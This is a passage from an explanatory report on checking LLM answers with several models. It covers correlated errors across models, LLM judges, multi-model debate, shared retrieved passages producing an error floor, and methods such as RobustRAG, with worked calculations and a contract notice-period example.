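
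That is a good result for the product as a whole, but the two systems differ in much more than the reviewer. Researcher using a single model is a closer comparison. Critique scored 3.33 points higher than that version for breadth and depth, 3.04 higher for presentation and 2.58 higher for factual accuracy. The gains were statistically significant in eight of the ten subject areas.

These scores measure report quality, not how often Critique's reports contain fabricated claims. A report may score higher on factual accuracy because the reviewer removed a false statement or because it added a correct fact that the criteria called for. A gain of 2.58 points doesn't mean 2.58% fewer reports contain a fabricated claim. To measure that, Microsoft would need to count the unsupported claims in reports from both versions.

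### Does the reviewer need to be a different model?

Critique adds both a second pass and a different model, and either could explain the gains. Microsoft could separate the two effects by having GPT review GPT's drafts, but its post reports no such test. Till and colleagues separated them in voting experiments and found that a mix of models had a small advantage over repeated answers from the best one. The evidence on reviewing is less clear.

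*ACT as Human* (2025) found that GPT-4o was about as good at spotting its own likely errors as other models were. GPT-4o answered questions about medical images with 69.85% accuracy. A model then flagged the answers most likely to be wrong, about 30% of the total, and people checked those and corrected the errors they found. Accuracy rose to 86.87% when GPT-4o flagged its own answers and to between 85.70% and 87.94% when one of five other models did the flagging. Having people check a random selection of answers would have raised accuracy to only 78.89%, so the flagging helped.

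In *Reviewer Capability Governs Rejection Targeting, Not Repair Skill*, Tanveer (2026) gave 100 olympiad mathematics problems to a small Gemini model, which could revise an answer if a reviewer rejected it. Accuracy was 52% without a review, 58% when the model reviewed its own answers, and 64% when a model from another family reviewed them. The gap between the two reviewers could easily be due to chance (p = 0.238).

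However, the Gemini model rejected 35% of its own correct answers, while the outside reviewer rejected only 2%. Self-review did little harm only because the model usually kept the correct answers it had rejected. A third reviewer, too weak to solve the problems, accepted nearly everything and changed no final answers.

The most direct test is in *When Does a Second Model Help?*, where Song (2026) planted 150 errors in 30 pieces of code, tutorials and presentation scripts that Claude Opus 4.6 had probably written. Two separate reviews by the same Claude model found 42.7% of the errors, while one review by Claude and one by an outside model found 56.7%, a statistically significant improvement. Claude and the outside model noticed partly different errors, which is the benefit vendors of multi-model products promise.

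But the mixed pair didn't do significantly better than two reviews by GPT-5.4, the strongest outside model. The improvement may therefore have come from GPT-5.4's ability at this task rather than from mixing models. Gemini 2.5 Flash, a cheaper outside model, did no better than Claude reviewing its own work. Song also had to discard one set of Claude's reviews because they couldn't be confirmed as unedited model output, and the remaining Claude records lack the original responses. On this evidence, a company should test how well a reviewing model finds errors in the kind of documents the company uses before paying extra for one from a different developer.

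## Why do different models give the same wrong answer?

The 0.4% error rate for two agreeing models depends on the assumption that an error by one model doesn't make an error by the other more likely. Some engineers relied on the same assumption for ordinary software long before companies used language models. In N-version programming, several people or teams write the same program separately, and the system runs all the versions and uses the output that most of them produce. The Airbus A310, for example, used two programs to control its slats and flaps, and the system disconnected if their outputs differed too much.

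### Programs that failed together

*An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) tested whether separately written programs fail independently. Students at two universities wrote 27 programs from a single specification for a simple anti-missile system. Each program had to read radar data and decide whether to launch an interceptor. The students were told not to discuss the project with each other. After passing 200 random test cases, each program ran on a million more, and software compared the results with those of a heavily tested reference program.

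The programs were very reliable individually. Six never failed, and even the worst was right on 99% of cases. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 cases, about ten times the roughly 126 expected if failures were independent. Eight programs failed at once on two cases.

About half of the faults appeared in more than one program. One part of the task was to decide whether three points lie on a straight line, which a program can do by checking whether the angle at one of the points is 0 or 180 degrees. More than one student checked for 0 and forgot 180. In questionnaires, the students also largely agreed on which parts of the task were most difficult.

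Some supporters of N-version programming attacked the experiment. In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson accused them of making inaccurate statements about it. The original conclusion was only that using several versions may still help, but perhaps less than predicted by a calculation that assumes the versions fail independently.

Difficult questions can make programs or models fail together even if they have nothing else in common. Suppose two models are always right on 80% of a company's questions, and on the other 20% each is wrong half the time, independently of the other. Each has an overall error rate of 10%. Both are wrong on 0.2 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 5% of all questions, five times the 1% expected if their errors were independent across the whole set. If one model is wrong, the question must be a hard one, so the other model has a 50% chance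 of being wrong too.

### How often language models share errors

The largest comparison of language models is *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025), which covers more than 350 models. Most of its data comes from two public leaderboards of multiple-choice tests. On Stanford's HELM leaderboard, 71 models answered 14,042 questions with four options each. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time on average, compared with a third if they had picked among the wrong options at random. On the leaderboard of the model-sharing site Hugging Face, where most questions had ten options, the figures were 42% and 13%.

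Two models can give the same wrong answer more often than random picking would predict simply because some wrong options are more plausible than others. But whether they match for that reason or because of similar training, a company that relies on agreement between them won't catch the error.

Models from the same company gave the same wrong answer more often, by about 2 percentage points on HELM and 7 on the Hugging Face leaderboard. More accurate models also had more similar errors, even when they came from different companies, so a business that compares the best models from two vendors may still get the same mistakes from both. In one extreme case, a Google model and one from the company Writer gave the same answer to 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong, although Kim and colleagues knew of no public link between the two.

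*HalluScore* (2026) measures the overlap between the sets of questions on which two models hallucinate. The overlap was 61.6% between Claude Opus and Claude Sonnet and 65.8% between two DeepSeek models, but below 35% between GPT-5 and most other models, probably in part because GPT-5 hallucinated on fewer questions. This doesn't contradict the earlier results on strong models, because two models may seldom fail on the same question but still tend to give the same wrong answer when they do.

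More recent models share errors too. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models on 305 legal questions with four options each. On average, the models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time. This figure isn't directly comparable to the 60% from HELM, which describes pairs of models rather than whole groups of failing models.

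A majority vote among the 15 models was right on 84.3% of the questions, while Gemini 3.1 Pro alone was right on 90.5%. The models averaged about 75%, and a vote among 15 models with that accuracy and independent errors would have been right more than 98% of the time. For 98.4% of the questions, at least one model gave the right answer, but a vote can't identify which one. Manrique and colleagues conclude that majority voting doesn't help, although the vote beat 11 of the 15 models.

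Denisov-Blanch, Kazdan and colleagues (2026), in *Consensus is Not Verification*, found no consistent gain from voting on 335 yes-or-no questions about common sense, general facts, expert subjects and future events. They collected 25 answers to each question from each of five open models, and also tried giving more weight to answers that the models rated as confident. On the 35 expert questions, accuracy was 5.7%, far below the 50% expected from guessing. This is partly because those questions came from a benchmark whose makers excluded questions that leading models could answer. *Truthfulness Does Not Scale Like Reasoning*, a 2026 conference paper that appears to be the same study under a new title, also warns against treating agreement as proof.

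*When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (Ding, 2026) mostly examined whether a model agrees with itself. GPT-4.1 answered each graduate-level science question in GPQA Diamond 50 times. It often gave the same answer in at least 80% of its attempts at a question, and that answer was wrong for 48% of those questions. Agreement still predicted correctness in all 12 set-ups that Ding compared, but only weakly.

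In a small additional test, Ding compared GPT-4.1 with three Claude models on 46 of these questions. The table's chance figures for this test take into account how often each model picks each wrong option.

| Test | Type of answer | Same wrong answer | Expected by chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kim and colleagues, HELM | Four options | 60% | 33% |
| Kim and colleagues, Hugging Face | Three to ten options | 42% | 13% |
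| Ding, GPT-4.1 and Claude Haiku 4.5 | Four options | 10 of 15 shared errors | 31% |
| Ding, GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Four options | 10 of 14 shared errors | 38% |
| Ding, GPT-4.1 and Claude Opus 4.7 | Four options | 6 of 12 shared errors | 27% |
| Denisov-Blanch and colleagues, mathematics | Free answer | 53% of questions that several models got wrong | Not reported |

The result for Claude Opus 4.7 could be due to chance. All four models gave the wrong answer to six of the 46 questions, and a faulty answer key may explain some of those errors.

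### What these tests leave out

All of these tests except the mathematics one were multiple-choice or yes-or-no, and the models worked without retrieved documents. A short list of options makes matching errors more likely, but it also makes the questions easier because the right answer is on the list. In the Colombian study, no model scored above 0.45 out of 1 for factual correctness when writing its own answers. The percentages in the table therefore can't predict how often two models will agree on a wrong answer about a company's contracts.

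The mathematics result shows that models can make the same error without a list of options to choose from, since a wrong number can be almost anything. *When LLMs Invent Rust Crates* (2026) examines fabrication in the programming language Rust. Rust programmers build on packages of shared code, and models sometimes refer to code that doesn't exist. In the study, 55% of the code modules that models invented came from more than one model, compared with 25% of other kinds of invented code. A made-up name can therefore be plausible enough for several models to produce it.

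### The agreement calculation with shared errors

The calculation for two models needs only two changes to allow for shared errors. Suppose again that each model is wrong on 10% of questions. This time, when the first is wrong, the second is wrong half the time. When both are wrong, they give the same answer 60% of the time, as on HELM. Out of 1,000 questions:

- Both models are right on 850.
- One is right and the other wrong on 100.
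- Both are wrong but give different answers on 20.
- Both give the same wrong answer on 30.

The models agree on 880 questions, and 30 of those answers (about 3.4%) are wrong. This is about eight times the 0.4% expected if the models' errors were independent, but well below one model's 10% error rate. A company that now gets 100 wrong answers per 1,000 questions would get 30 if it accepted only agreed answers.

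The models would also disagree on only 120 questions, compared with 187 if their errors were independent. That saves staff time, but part of the saving comes from shared errors that the check misses. Low disagreement can therefore mean either that the models are accurate or that they make the same mistakes.

For other values, let e be each model's error rate, r the chance that the second model is wrong when the first is, and s the chance that they give the same answer when both are wrong. Then

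share of agreed answers that are wrong = e·r·s / (1 − 2e + e·r + e·r·s)

The table keeps e at 10%.

| Second model wrong when the first is (r) | Same answer when both are wrong (s) | Questions answered | Wrong among agreed answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% (independent) | 33% | 81.3% | 0.4% |
| 30% | 60% | 84.8% | 2.1% |
| 50% | 60% | 88.0% | 3.4% |
| 50% | 100% (yes-or-no questions) | 90.0% | 5.6% |
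| 80% | 90% | 95.2% | 7.6% |

A company can estimate r and s by giving both models questions that people have already answered correctly, but it needs a lot of them. With 300 questions and a 10% error rate, the first model makes only about 30 errors. If the second model shares 15 of those, the true value of r could plausibly be anywhere from a third to two thirds.

### Why the errors coincide

Different developers train their models on much of the same text. If a false belief is common in that text, such as the myth that goldfish have a three-second memory, several models can learn it independently.

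Missing information can also lead different models to the same wrong answer. *When LLMs Invent Rust Crates* suggests that gaps in the training text explain why models invent the same modules. Models trained on similar text assign high probability to similar names. In the same way, they may all produce the same common notice period when the actual one is missing.

Some of the hardest questions in the Colombian study required information that none of the models had, and adding more models won't supply a missing document. Two asked about a specific government resolution whose text wasn't in the prompt. Another depended on a court ruling too recent to be in the training data. One question was itself faulty, with an answer option that read "thirty percent (10%)", which more models won't fix either. The models also tended to choose a specific option when the correct answer was "both" or "none of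 the above".

Models also share tendencies that have little to do with facts. Denisov-Blanch and colleagues gave models strings of 32 random characters followed by an instruction to choose A, B, C or D. There was no right answer, but some pairs of models matched more often than chance would explain, even after accounting for how often each model picked each letter. The highest score was 0.35, on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. They attribute these matches to similarities in how the models work. Similar training methods are one possible source of those similarities, but the experiment doesn't identify the cause.

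The order of the options can matter too. When Ding shuffled the options in 48 questions, GPT-4.1 mini's accuracy fell from 50% to 29%, although the sample was too small to measure the drop precisely. Both GPT models tested tended to avoid option D, regardless of its content. Some of the matching errors in multiple-choice tests may therefore come from the position of the options, and such errors would matter less when employees ask questions in their own words.

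### When models grade other models

Shared errors also affect LLM judges, the models that many companies use to grade answers. Suppose a judge marks an answer right whenever it matches the judge's own. Out of 100 questions, the judge gets 10 wrong and the model being graded gets 20 wrong. Both are wrong on 8, and on 5 of those they give the same answer. They are both right on 100 − 10 − 20 + 8 = 78 questions, so the judge marks 78 + 5 = 83 of the model's answers right, although only 80 are.

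If the two models swap roles, they still match on 83 questions, but the model being graded now has a true score of 90. A judge therefore overrates a model weaker than itself and underrates a stronger one. Kim and colleagues found this pattern on the leaderboards, where each judge they tested overrated models less accurate than itself, especially those from the same company or model family. A vendor that uses one of its own models to grade another may unintentionally report too low an error rate.

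A panel of judges reduces this problem less than the panel's size suggests. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) tested nine models from seven developers on 1,000 pairs of short texts. The models had to decide whether the second text followed from the first, contradicted it or did neither, which is much the same job as checking whether a passage supports an answer. Kohli took the majority view of 100 people as the right answer for each pair.

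All nine judges agreed on 319 pairs and were wrong on 9.1% of them. With independent errors, the figure would have been about 0.02%. Kohli estimates how many independent votes the panel was worth with the formula

n_eff = k / (1 + (k − 1)φ)

where k is the number of judges and φ is the average correlation between their errors. A φ of 0 means that the errors are unrelated, and a φ of 1 means that the judges always fail together. Here φ was 0.391, so

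n_eff = 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391) ≈ 2.2

Adding judges with the same average correlation would never raise this above 1/0.391, or about 2.6. On another task, in which judges chose the better of two answers, φ was 0.44. The earlier example in which r was 50% implies the same correlation, so it isn't unusually pessimistic.

The panel did about as well as the best single judge on this set of texts (72.0% against 71.8%) and worse on two others (77.7% against 84.2%, and 88.7% against 91.2%). Using judges from different developers made little difference. The two with the most similar errors were Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Asking the judges to reason step by step made their errors more alike. More complex ways of combining the votes recovered little of the lost accuracy.

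Some pairs were ambiguous, and people also disagreed about them, so the 9.1% probably includes cases where the judges' answer was defensible. But even on pairs where at least 80% of people agreed, the nine judges' votes were equivalent to only 2.7 independent votes.

Other panels show similar losses. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026), ten judges were worth about 3.5 independent ones. *SynthAVE* (2026) checked online shopping labels with 21 combinations of models and prompts. Together they were worth 2.6 independent votes, though the panel still did better than every individual judge. Errors correlated at 0.53 within a model family and 0.34 across families, so adding a model from a new family helped more than adding another prompt. A panel can be worth paying for even if most of its votes are redundant, but a buyer shouldn't count each matching verdict as separate evidence.

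### How debate can spread an error

In a debate, each model reads the other models' answers and can revise its own before the system settles on a final answer. This can correct a mistake, but it can also lead a model to drop a correct answer. In Hu's *One Axis, No Brake*, a small Qwen model correctly answered that an ice cube melts in a hand because heat moves from the hand to the ice. It switched to the opposite answer after being shown that three other models had chosen it.

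Reliably blocking only the harmful revisions would require identifying which original answers were right, because changing an answer can be harmful only if the original was right. A system that could do this would hardly need a debate. Hu tested signals such as the model's stated confidence and its internal activity. On a scale where 0.5 means guessing and 1 means perfect separation, the best signals scored between 0.64 and 0.89 at telling right original answers from wrong ones.

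A group's starting answers largely determined its final answer. On questions about common misconceptions, groups that began mostly right reached a correct consensus 71% to 100% of the time, compared with 0% to 32% for groups that began mostly wrong. Increasing the group from 6 to 24 models didn't help. Groups of different models got 60% to 66% of the questions right, while their best member got 71% to 77%.

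Hu also found that models abandoned right answers about 2.2 times as often when the opposing panel was unanimous as when it was divided. These were mostly small open models answering multiple-choice questions, and they saw only how many others had chosen each option. Models could do better in a debate where they give reasons or quote documents. Still, the results suggest that a company should record each model's first answer. If three models first answer 90, 60 and 60 days and then all settle on 60, a person should review the initial disagreement, which the final answers don't show.

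Repeated exchanges can turn a small bias into a large one. For example, if each exchange raises a group's average confidence in a false claim by half a percentage point, a group that starts at 40% reaches 100% after 120 exchanges. In *Network Topology Does Not Matter*, Dhayalkar (2026) measured how eight small models changed their confidence in a claim after a message from another model, then used the results to simulate groups of up to 10,000. For four of the eight models, the simulated groups became confident in false claims. This drift has much less time to build up in a product where two or three models exchange a couple of messages.

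### Choosing models for their differences

A company can recover some of the benefit of independent errors by choosing models that fail on different questions. *Don't Always Pick the Highest-Performing Model* (Turkmen, Buyukates and Bastopcu, 2026) introduces a method that starts with the most accurate model, then repeatedly adds the one whose answers provide the most new information about the right answer. Even an accurate model provides no new information if it always agrees with the models already chosen.

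In a test of 12 models on true-or-false questions made from a medical exam, the five most accurate models had a combined error rate of 17.0%. Four of those five were from OpenAI. The method instead chose two OpenAI models along with Qwen3, Kimi K2 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, and this team had an error rate of 16.3%. On questions from 57 general subjects, a team of six chosen the same way had an error rate of 14.1%, compared with 14.9% for the six most accurate models. In both tests, the method removed about one error in 20.

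The models need to be accurate as well as different from one another. A rule that put more weight on avoiding similar answers chose much weaker models, and its error rate on the medical questions levelled off at around 17.3%.

The method needs many questions with known answers. Turkmen and colleagues used about 6,700 for the medical test, both to choose the models and to learn which combinations of their answers usually indicated the correct answer. Most companies don't have that many checked questions about their own records. A simpler approach is to test a few strong models on the same few hundred questions, then choose the pair that least often gives the same wrong answer.

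Even a good choice leaves some errors that no number of models can remove. If all pairs of models are equally correlated, Turkmen and colleagues show that the error rate of the best possible combination approaches

Φ(Φ⁻¹(e) / √ρ)

as the number of models grows. Here e is each model's error rate, and ρ measures the correlation between the models' underlying tendencies to err, so it isn't the same number as φ. Φ gives the share of a standard bell curve that lies below a given point, and Φ⁻¹ does the reverse. With e at 10% and ρ at 0.55, the average for the medical questions, Φ⁻¹(0.10) is −1.28. Dividing by √0.55 gives −1.73, and 4.2% of the curve lies below that point. Unlimited models of this kind would still be wrong on about 4.2% of questions if they had to answer all of them. The system could lower that rate by declining questions on which the models are divided, but it would still give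 a wrong answer whenever nearly all of them made the same mistake.

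## What happens when several models read the same retrieved passages?

A company that already answers from a database can add an agreement check by sending the retrieved passages to several models. Models that share passages also share the faults in them, so the check can leave many more wrong answers than it would if the models' errors were independent. In the earlier calculation with independent errors, requiring two models to agree removed 96% of wrong answers. At that rate, if grounding leaves 7% of answers wrong, the check would cut that to about 0.3%. The real figure can be more than ten times higher.

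In the notice-period example, suppose the search returns the 2022 contract but misses the 2025 amendment. Three models read clause 14.2 and each answers 60 days. Their agreement is good evidence that they read the clause correctly, but it provides no evidence about the amendment, which none of them received.

### The error floor

Suppose that on 3% of questions the passages mislead every model, as the old contract does. On the other 97%, each model is wrong 4% of the time, independently of the other models, and when it is wrong it picks one of three wrong answers at random. A single model is then wrong on 3% + 0.97 × 4% ≈ 6.9% of all questions.

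| Rule | Questions answered | Wrong answers among those given |
|---|---|---|
| One model | 100% | 6.9% |
| Two models, both must agree | 92.4% | 3.3% |
| Three models, at least two must agree | 99.7% | 3.2% |
| Three models, all must agree | 88.8% | 3.4% |
| Ten models, all must agree | 67.5% | 4.4% |

Every rule lets through at least 3 wrong answers per 100 questions, because no model rejects an answer based on the misleading passage. Requiring more models to agree even raises the share of wrong answers among those given, because each extra model sometimes rejects a correct answer by mistake. Real results would probably be a little worse, since models also share errors from training, as Kim and colleagues found.

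Franz Dietrich and Christian List proved in *A model of jury decisions where all jurors have the same evidence* (2004) that juries have the same error floor. The classical Condorcet jury theorem assumes that each juror is right more than half the time and errs independently of the others. Under those assumptions, the chance of a correct majority approaches 100% as the jury grows. But Dietrich and List point out that real jurors all see the same evidence. If the wind blows an innocent person's hair to the crime scene, it can mislead all of them, and adding jurors doesn't help.

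For an odd number of equally able jurors, and evidence that is equally reliable in cases of guilt and innocence, their result simplifies to

chance of a correct majority = πM + (1 − π)(1 − M)

Here π is the chance that the evidence points to the truth, and M is the chance that most jurors interpret it as an ideal observer would. If π is 97% and each juror interprets the evidence properly 90% of the time, one juror is right 87.6% of the time, a majority of three is right 94.4% of the time, and a majority of nine is right 96.9% of the time. Adding more jurors cannot raise accuracy above 97%.

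The second term covers cases in which the evidence is misleading, but most jurors misread it and reach the truth by accident. This happens less often as the jurors improve. Similarly, a panel of better models will answer "60 days" from the old contract more consistently than careless models would.

A unanimous vote doesn't remove the limit either. If guilt and innocence are equally likely beforehand, a unanimous guilty verdict in this example can't raise the probability of guilt above 97%, however large the jury. The proof covers questions with two possible answers, but the reasoning also applies to notice periods.

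### Do bad passages mislead different models?

The floor would be lower if a passage that misled one model left the others unaffected. Amiraz, Cuconasu and colleagues (2025), in *The Distracting Effect*, tested this on seven open models from three families. They gave each model a passage that didn't answer the question, told it to reply "NO-RESPONSE" in such cases, and measured the probability that it would answer anyway. These probabilities correlated strongly across models, so a passage that misled one model was usually among the more misleading for the others too.

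However, this was a correlation between rankings, and some models resisted passages that misled others. One passage mentioned a popular but mistaken belief that the song "On the Road Again" first appeared in the film *Smokey and the Bandit II*. The three smallest models were about 97% likely or more to answer from it, compared with 4% for the largest. A panel that included the largest model would probably not have agreed on an answer. But this passage described the belief as mistaken, which gave a careful reader a reason to reject it, while the 2022 contract contains no such warning.

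Using a larger model gave only partial protection against misleading passages. When Amiraz and colleagues put a highly misleading passage next to the right one, the largest model's accuracy fell from 81.1% to 75.2%. After re-ranking, the irrelevant passages near the top of the results were also more misleading on average. Better search may therefore return fewer bad passages, but those that remain may be more convincing.

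*TriShieldRAG* (Mohanty, Patel and colleagues, 2026) reports a more extreme test, in which models from three vendors read the same corrupted passages. The models almost always gave wrong answers, yet their agreement score was 0.96, where 1 is full agreement.

### Errors that the comparison still catches

Comparing answers from models that read the same passages works best against mistakes that only one model makes. The table assumes that the search has found the amendment, except where noted.

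| Error | Example | Does the comparison expose it? |
|---|---|---|
| One model misreads a passage | It takes the 60-day payment period for the notice period | Usually, because the others answer 90 days |
| One model adds something from training | It mentions a fee for leaving early | Usually, if the software compares each claim |
| One model miscalculates | It says notice for 31 December must be sent by 12 October, not 2 October | Usually |
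| Several models misread an ambiguous sentence | They apply the buyer's notice period to the supplier | Often not |
| The passages lack the answer and the models guess | They invent different exit fees | Often, because the guesses differ |
| The passages contain a wrong or outdated answer | The search finds only the 2022 contract | Rarely |

In the second run by Leung and colleagues, a little over half of the wrong answers arose at the writing stage, and additional models reading the same passages would have had the best chance of catching those. That share is only a rough guide to how many errors they would have caught, because several models can misread a passage in the same way, and models can still give conflicting guesses when the search fails.

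A company can estimate the benefit of more models before paying for them by checking the passages its present system retrieved for, say, 50 wrong answers. If most of the prompts contained the right passage, a second model may help a lot. If most didn't, the money would be better spent on improving search or the documents.

### The Binghamton protocol

In May 2026, Binghamton University reported "no hallucinations" in a test that combined the two methods. Its *AI without hallucinations* (2026) describes 10,000 experiments in which seven models had to consult a database of medical terms and then vote. At least four models supported 76.85% of the answers, and two or three supported the remaining 23.15%.

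Hamed and Rocha (2026), in *Protocol for evaluating ChatGPT in biomedical association generation and verification*, started with 10,000 model-generated symptoms, often described in everyday words. The system had to match each one to an entry in the Symptom Ontology, a standard list that gives every symptom an ID number. It didn't diagnose anyone. Their earlier method, which looked for the exact term or a listed synonym, had worked for only 40% to 64% of symptoms.

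In the new version, a vector search finds the 30 entries closest in meaning to each symptom. Each of seven open models from five developers then chooses the best match, and the software keeps the entry with the most votes. For "puffy face", the system chose "facial edema". Because all the models choose from the same 30 entries, they can't pick the right entry if the search missed it.

Hamed and Rocha do not report checking the majority answers against correct ones. They write that the vote proved the matches accurate, but their evidence is the agreement itself. They did examine several samples of 20 symptoms that received only two or three votes. None of these symptoms appeared word for word in the ontology. They looked up the chosen entries by hand and described the matches as correct, but some of the matches in their published sample are doubtful.

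| Generated symptom | Entry chosen by two or three models |
|---|---|
| pulmonary hemorrhage | bronchopulmonary bleeding |
| loss of mental skills | inability to think clearly |
| frequent pneumothorax (collapsed lung) | pleuritic chest pain |
| copper glycosylation deficit | memory impairment |
| copper-coloredwillappearinjson | darkening of skin |

The matches in the top two rows are good. A collapsed lung can cause chest pain, but the two aren't the same. The garbled text in the last row isn't a symptom, so the system should have declined to match it. "No hallucinations" therefore means that the system matched every input to a real entry from the list, whether or not it was the right one.

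The majority answers are probably better than these, but the vote counts can't show how much better. If seven models each picked one of 30 entries at random, at least two would match 53% of the time, so two matching votes are weak evidence. Four or more would match only about 0.1% of the time. The 76.85% figure therefore shows that the models interpreted most of the phrases similarly, which is useful but doesn't measure accuracy.

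Hamed suggested repeating the experiment with seven models drawn at random from a pool of 100, to increase confidence in the voting. That would show more clearly which entries models prefer. A medical coder could check whether those entries are right by matching 300 randomly chosen symptoms from the majority group to entries without seeing the votes. If all 300 of the coder's choices matched the system's, the error rate for majority answers would probably be below 1%.

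### Separate searches and separate sources

Dietrich and List note that the classical jury result can hold if each juror has an independent piece of evidence. A company can get closer to this by giving each model its own search. One model might use vector search and another keyword search, which could find an amendment that vector search ranked too low.

Suppose each search misleads its model on 3% of questions, and half of those questions are the same for both. Both models are then misled on 1.5% of questions, and exactly one is misled on another 3%. The rate of agreed errors caused by bad passages falls from 3% to at most 1.5%, but the company has to run a second search and have someone settle the new disagreements. A second search doesn't help if nobody uploaded the amendment, because both searches use the same database.

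Using separate sources can help even then. The contract archive may lack the amendment while the purchasing system already lists 90 days. *Retrieval-Augmented Generation with Estimation of Source Reliability* (2024) describes a system that produces one answer from each source, then takes a vote weighted by source reliability. If the archive has a weight of 1 and the purchasing system a weight of 2, the vote selects 90 days.

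Setting those weights requires estimating reliability, which usually means paying people to check facts. Each added source also requires more computation, since the system generates an answer for every one. Sources may also be less independent than they look. If an employee copied "60 days" from the 2022 contract into the purchasing system, the system would count one piece of evidence as two votes.

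### Answering from each passage alone

Some systems have the model answer from each passage separately, then combine the answers. *Certifiably Robust RAG against Retrieval Corruption* (Xiang, Wu and colleagues, 2024) presents the best-known example, RobustRAG, which is designed to limit the harm from a few bad passages.

For multiple-choice questions, RobustRAG takes a vote. Suppose ten passages are retrieved and one of them is bad. If five of the other nine lead the model to answer A, three to answer B and one to "I don't know", the bad passage can raise B to four votes at most, so A still wins whatever that passage contains. In general, bad passages can't change the result if the winner's lead among the unaffected passages is larger than the number of bad ones.

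Answers in ordinary sentences need another step before the software can count them. One version of RobustRAG extracts the keywords from each answer and counts each keyword only once per answer, so a bad passage can add at most one to any keyword's count, however often it repeats the word. It then gives the model the keywords that appear in enough answers, without the passages, and asks for a final answer.

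On 100 questions from the RealtimeQA benchmark, this version answered 71% correctly, compared with 69% for an ordinary RAG system using the same model. For 38% of the questions, Xiang and colleagues proved that the answer would stay correct no matter what one bad passage in ten contained. On the multiple-choice version, the proof covered 69% to 71% of questions, depending on the model. The remaining answers may also stay correct despite a bad passage, but the proof doesn't cover them.

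The method assumes that useful passages outnumber bad ones. When half of the ten passages were bad, the proof covered no questions. Outdated facts can easily break this assumption in a company. The old notice period of 60 days may appear in the 2022 contract, a summary for new staff and a supplier list, while only the amendment gives the new one. A vote by passage then favours the old period by three to one. A model that reads all four together might notice that the amendment replaces clause 14.2, so separating the passages could make this answer worse.

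Separating the passages also makes it harder to answer questions that need facts from several of them, such as which of two suppliers requires longer notice. Xiang and colleagues tested only questions that don't require this. RobustRAG took 1.16 to 3.65 times as long as ordinary RAG. It usually lost little accuracy on short answers, but the loss reached 7 percentage points in one case. Grouping three passages together removed that loss, though the proof then covered fewer questions.

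A debate between copies of a model that have each read a different passage can restore some of the lost context. Wang, Prasad and colleagues (2025), in *Retrieval-Augmented Generation with Conflicting Evidence*, assign each document to a separate copy of one model. Each copy answers from its own document, another step summarises the answers, and the copies can revise their answers in later rounds. The system can also give more than one valid answer, such as 1963 for the basketball player and 1956 for the professor when asked for Michael Jordan's birth year. An employee asking about a supplier that has two contracts with the company would need a similar reply.

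This method improved accuracy by up to 15.8 percentage points on a test with false documents and by up to 11.4 points on one with ambiguous questions. Wang and colleagues also built a harder test that mixes ambiguity, false documents and irrelevant ones, on which the best ordinary system scored only 32.6%. Their method helped there too, but a large gap remained, especially when more documents supported the wrong answer than the right one. The method also takes many model calls. With five documents and three rounds, one question could require 18 calls, 15 for answers and three for summaries.

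### A date or version rule

Ordinary software can check for outdated documents without using a model. For example, the company could store a list of amendments with each contract. When a search returns the 2022 contract, the software reads the list and adds the 2025 amendment to the prompt. If the amendment's file is missing, the software blocks the answer and alerts a person. This works even if every model would have made the same mistake.

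Filtering out obsolete entries is simpler still. In the published Binghamton sample, the models matched two of the 20 symptoms to entries whose names began with "obsolete". One line of code could have removed those entries before they reached any model.

If replaced documents cause two thirds of the 3% floor and the rule catches 90% of those cases, the floor falls to 3% − 0.9 × 2% = 1.2%. The rule takes almost no computing, but linking amendments to 5,000 contracts at five minutes each would take staff more than 400 hours, and they would have to update the links whenever a contract changed.

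The rule also needs careful design. "Use the newest document" would fail if the newest file were an unsigned draft or an amendment that changed only the price. The upload date may also differ from the date a change takes effect. Xiang and colleagues don't rely on timestamps because outsiders can manipulate them. Manipulation is a serious concern for web pages but a smaller one for a database that only the company's staff can edit. The more likely problem there is that nobody recorded the amendment, in which case the rule can't help and the models will still agree on 60 days.

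## What can be guaranteed, and under what conditions?

A company that combines a database, several models and a rule about outdated contracts still can't prove that the next answer will be right. A hard guarantee has to follow from how the system works, and in these systems a model still chooses the answer's words by probability.

### Why instructions and agreement don't rule errors out

A model gives every possible next piece of text a score and then converts the scores into probabilities. *Non-Determinism of "Deterministic" LLM Settings* (2024) gives the usual formula, where yᵢ is the score of piece i and T is a setting called the temperature:

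probability of piece i = e^(yᵢ/T) / Σⱼ e^(yⱼ/T)

Because e raised to any power is more than zero, every piece has some chance of being chosen at any temperature above zero. Suppose the 2025 amendment is in the prompt and the scores for "90", "60" and "30" are 8, 4 and 0. At a temperature of 1, their probabilities are about 98.2%, 1.8% and 0.03%. If a stricter instruction raises the score of "90" to 12, the chance of "60" falls to about 0.03%, but not to zero. *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (Kalai and Vempala, 2023) makes the same point about whole texts. A model that gives every text a positive probability will sometimes write a false one, though rarely if the probability of false texts is small.

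Some systems discard the least likely pieces before choosing, so those pieces can't be chosen. But the least likely pieces aren't always the false ones. If the prompt contains only the 2022 contract, the system may discard "90", the correct piece.

An agreement check has the same weakness, because all the models can wrongly answer "60 days" to the same question. Matching answers are evidence that the answer is right, but they don't prove it, however many models agree.

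### Why a deterministic system can keep repeating a mistake

Engineers can set a model's temperature to zero so that it always picks the highest-scoring piece of text next. In theory, the same prompt then always produces the same answer.

In practice, a model may not repeat its answer exactly when given the same question. Servers process many customers' requests together in batches, and the size of the batch can change how the software adds up long lists of numbers. This causes tiny rounding differences that can tip a close choice between two pieces of text. *The Token Not Taken* (2026) credits this explanation to He and colleagues at the AI company Thinking Machines Lab. *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) reports that the variation is negligible for pieces with a probability near 0 or 1 but significant for those between 0.2 and 0.8, where the model is undecided. *Reproducibility is the New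 Copyleft* (2026) describes exact repetition as an engineering problem that developers can solve.

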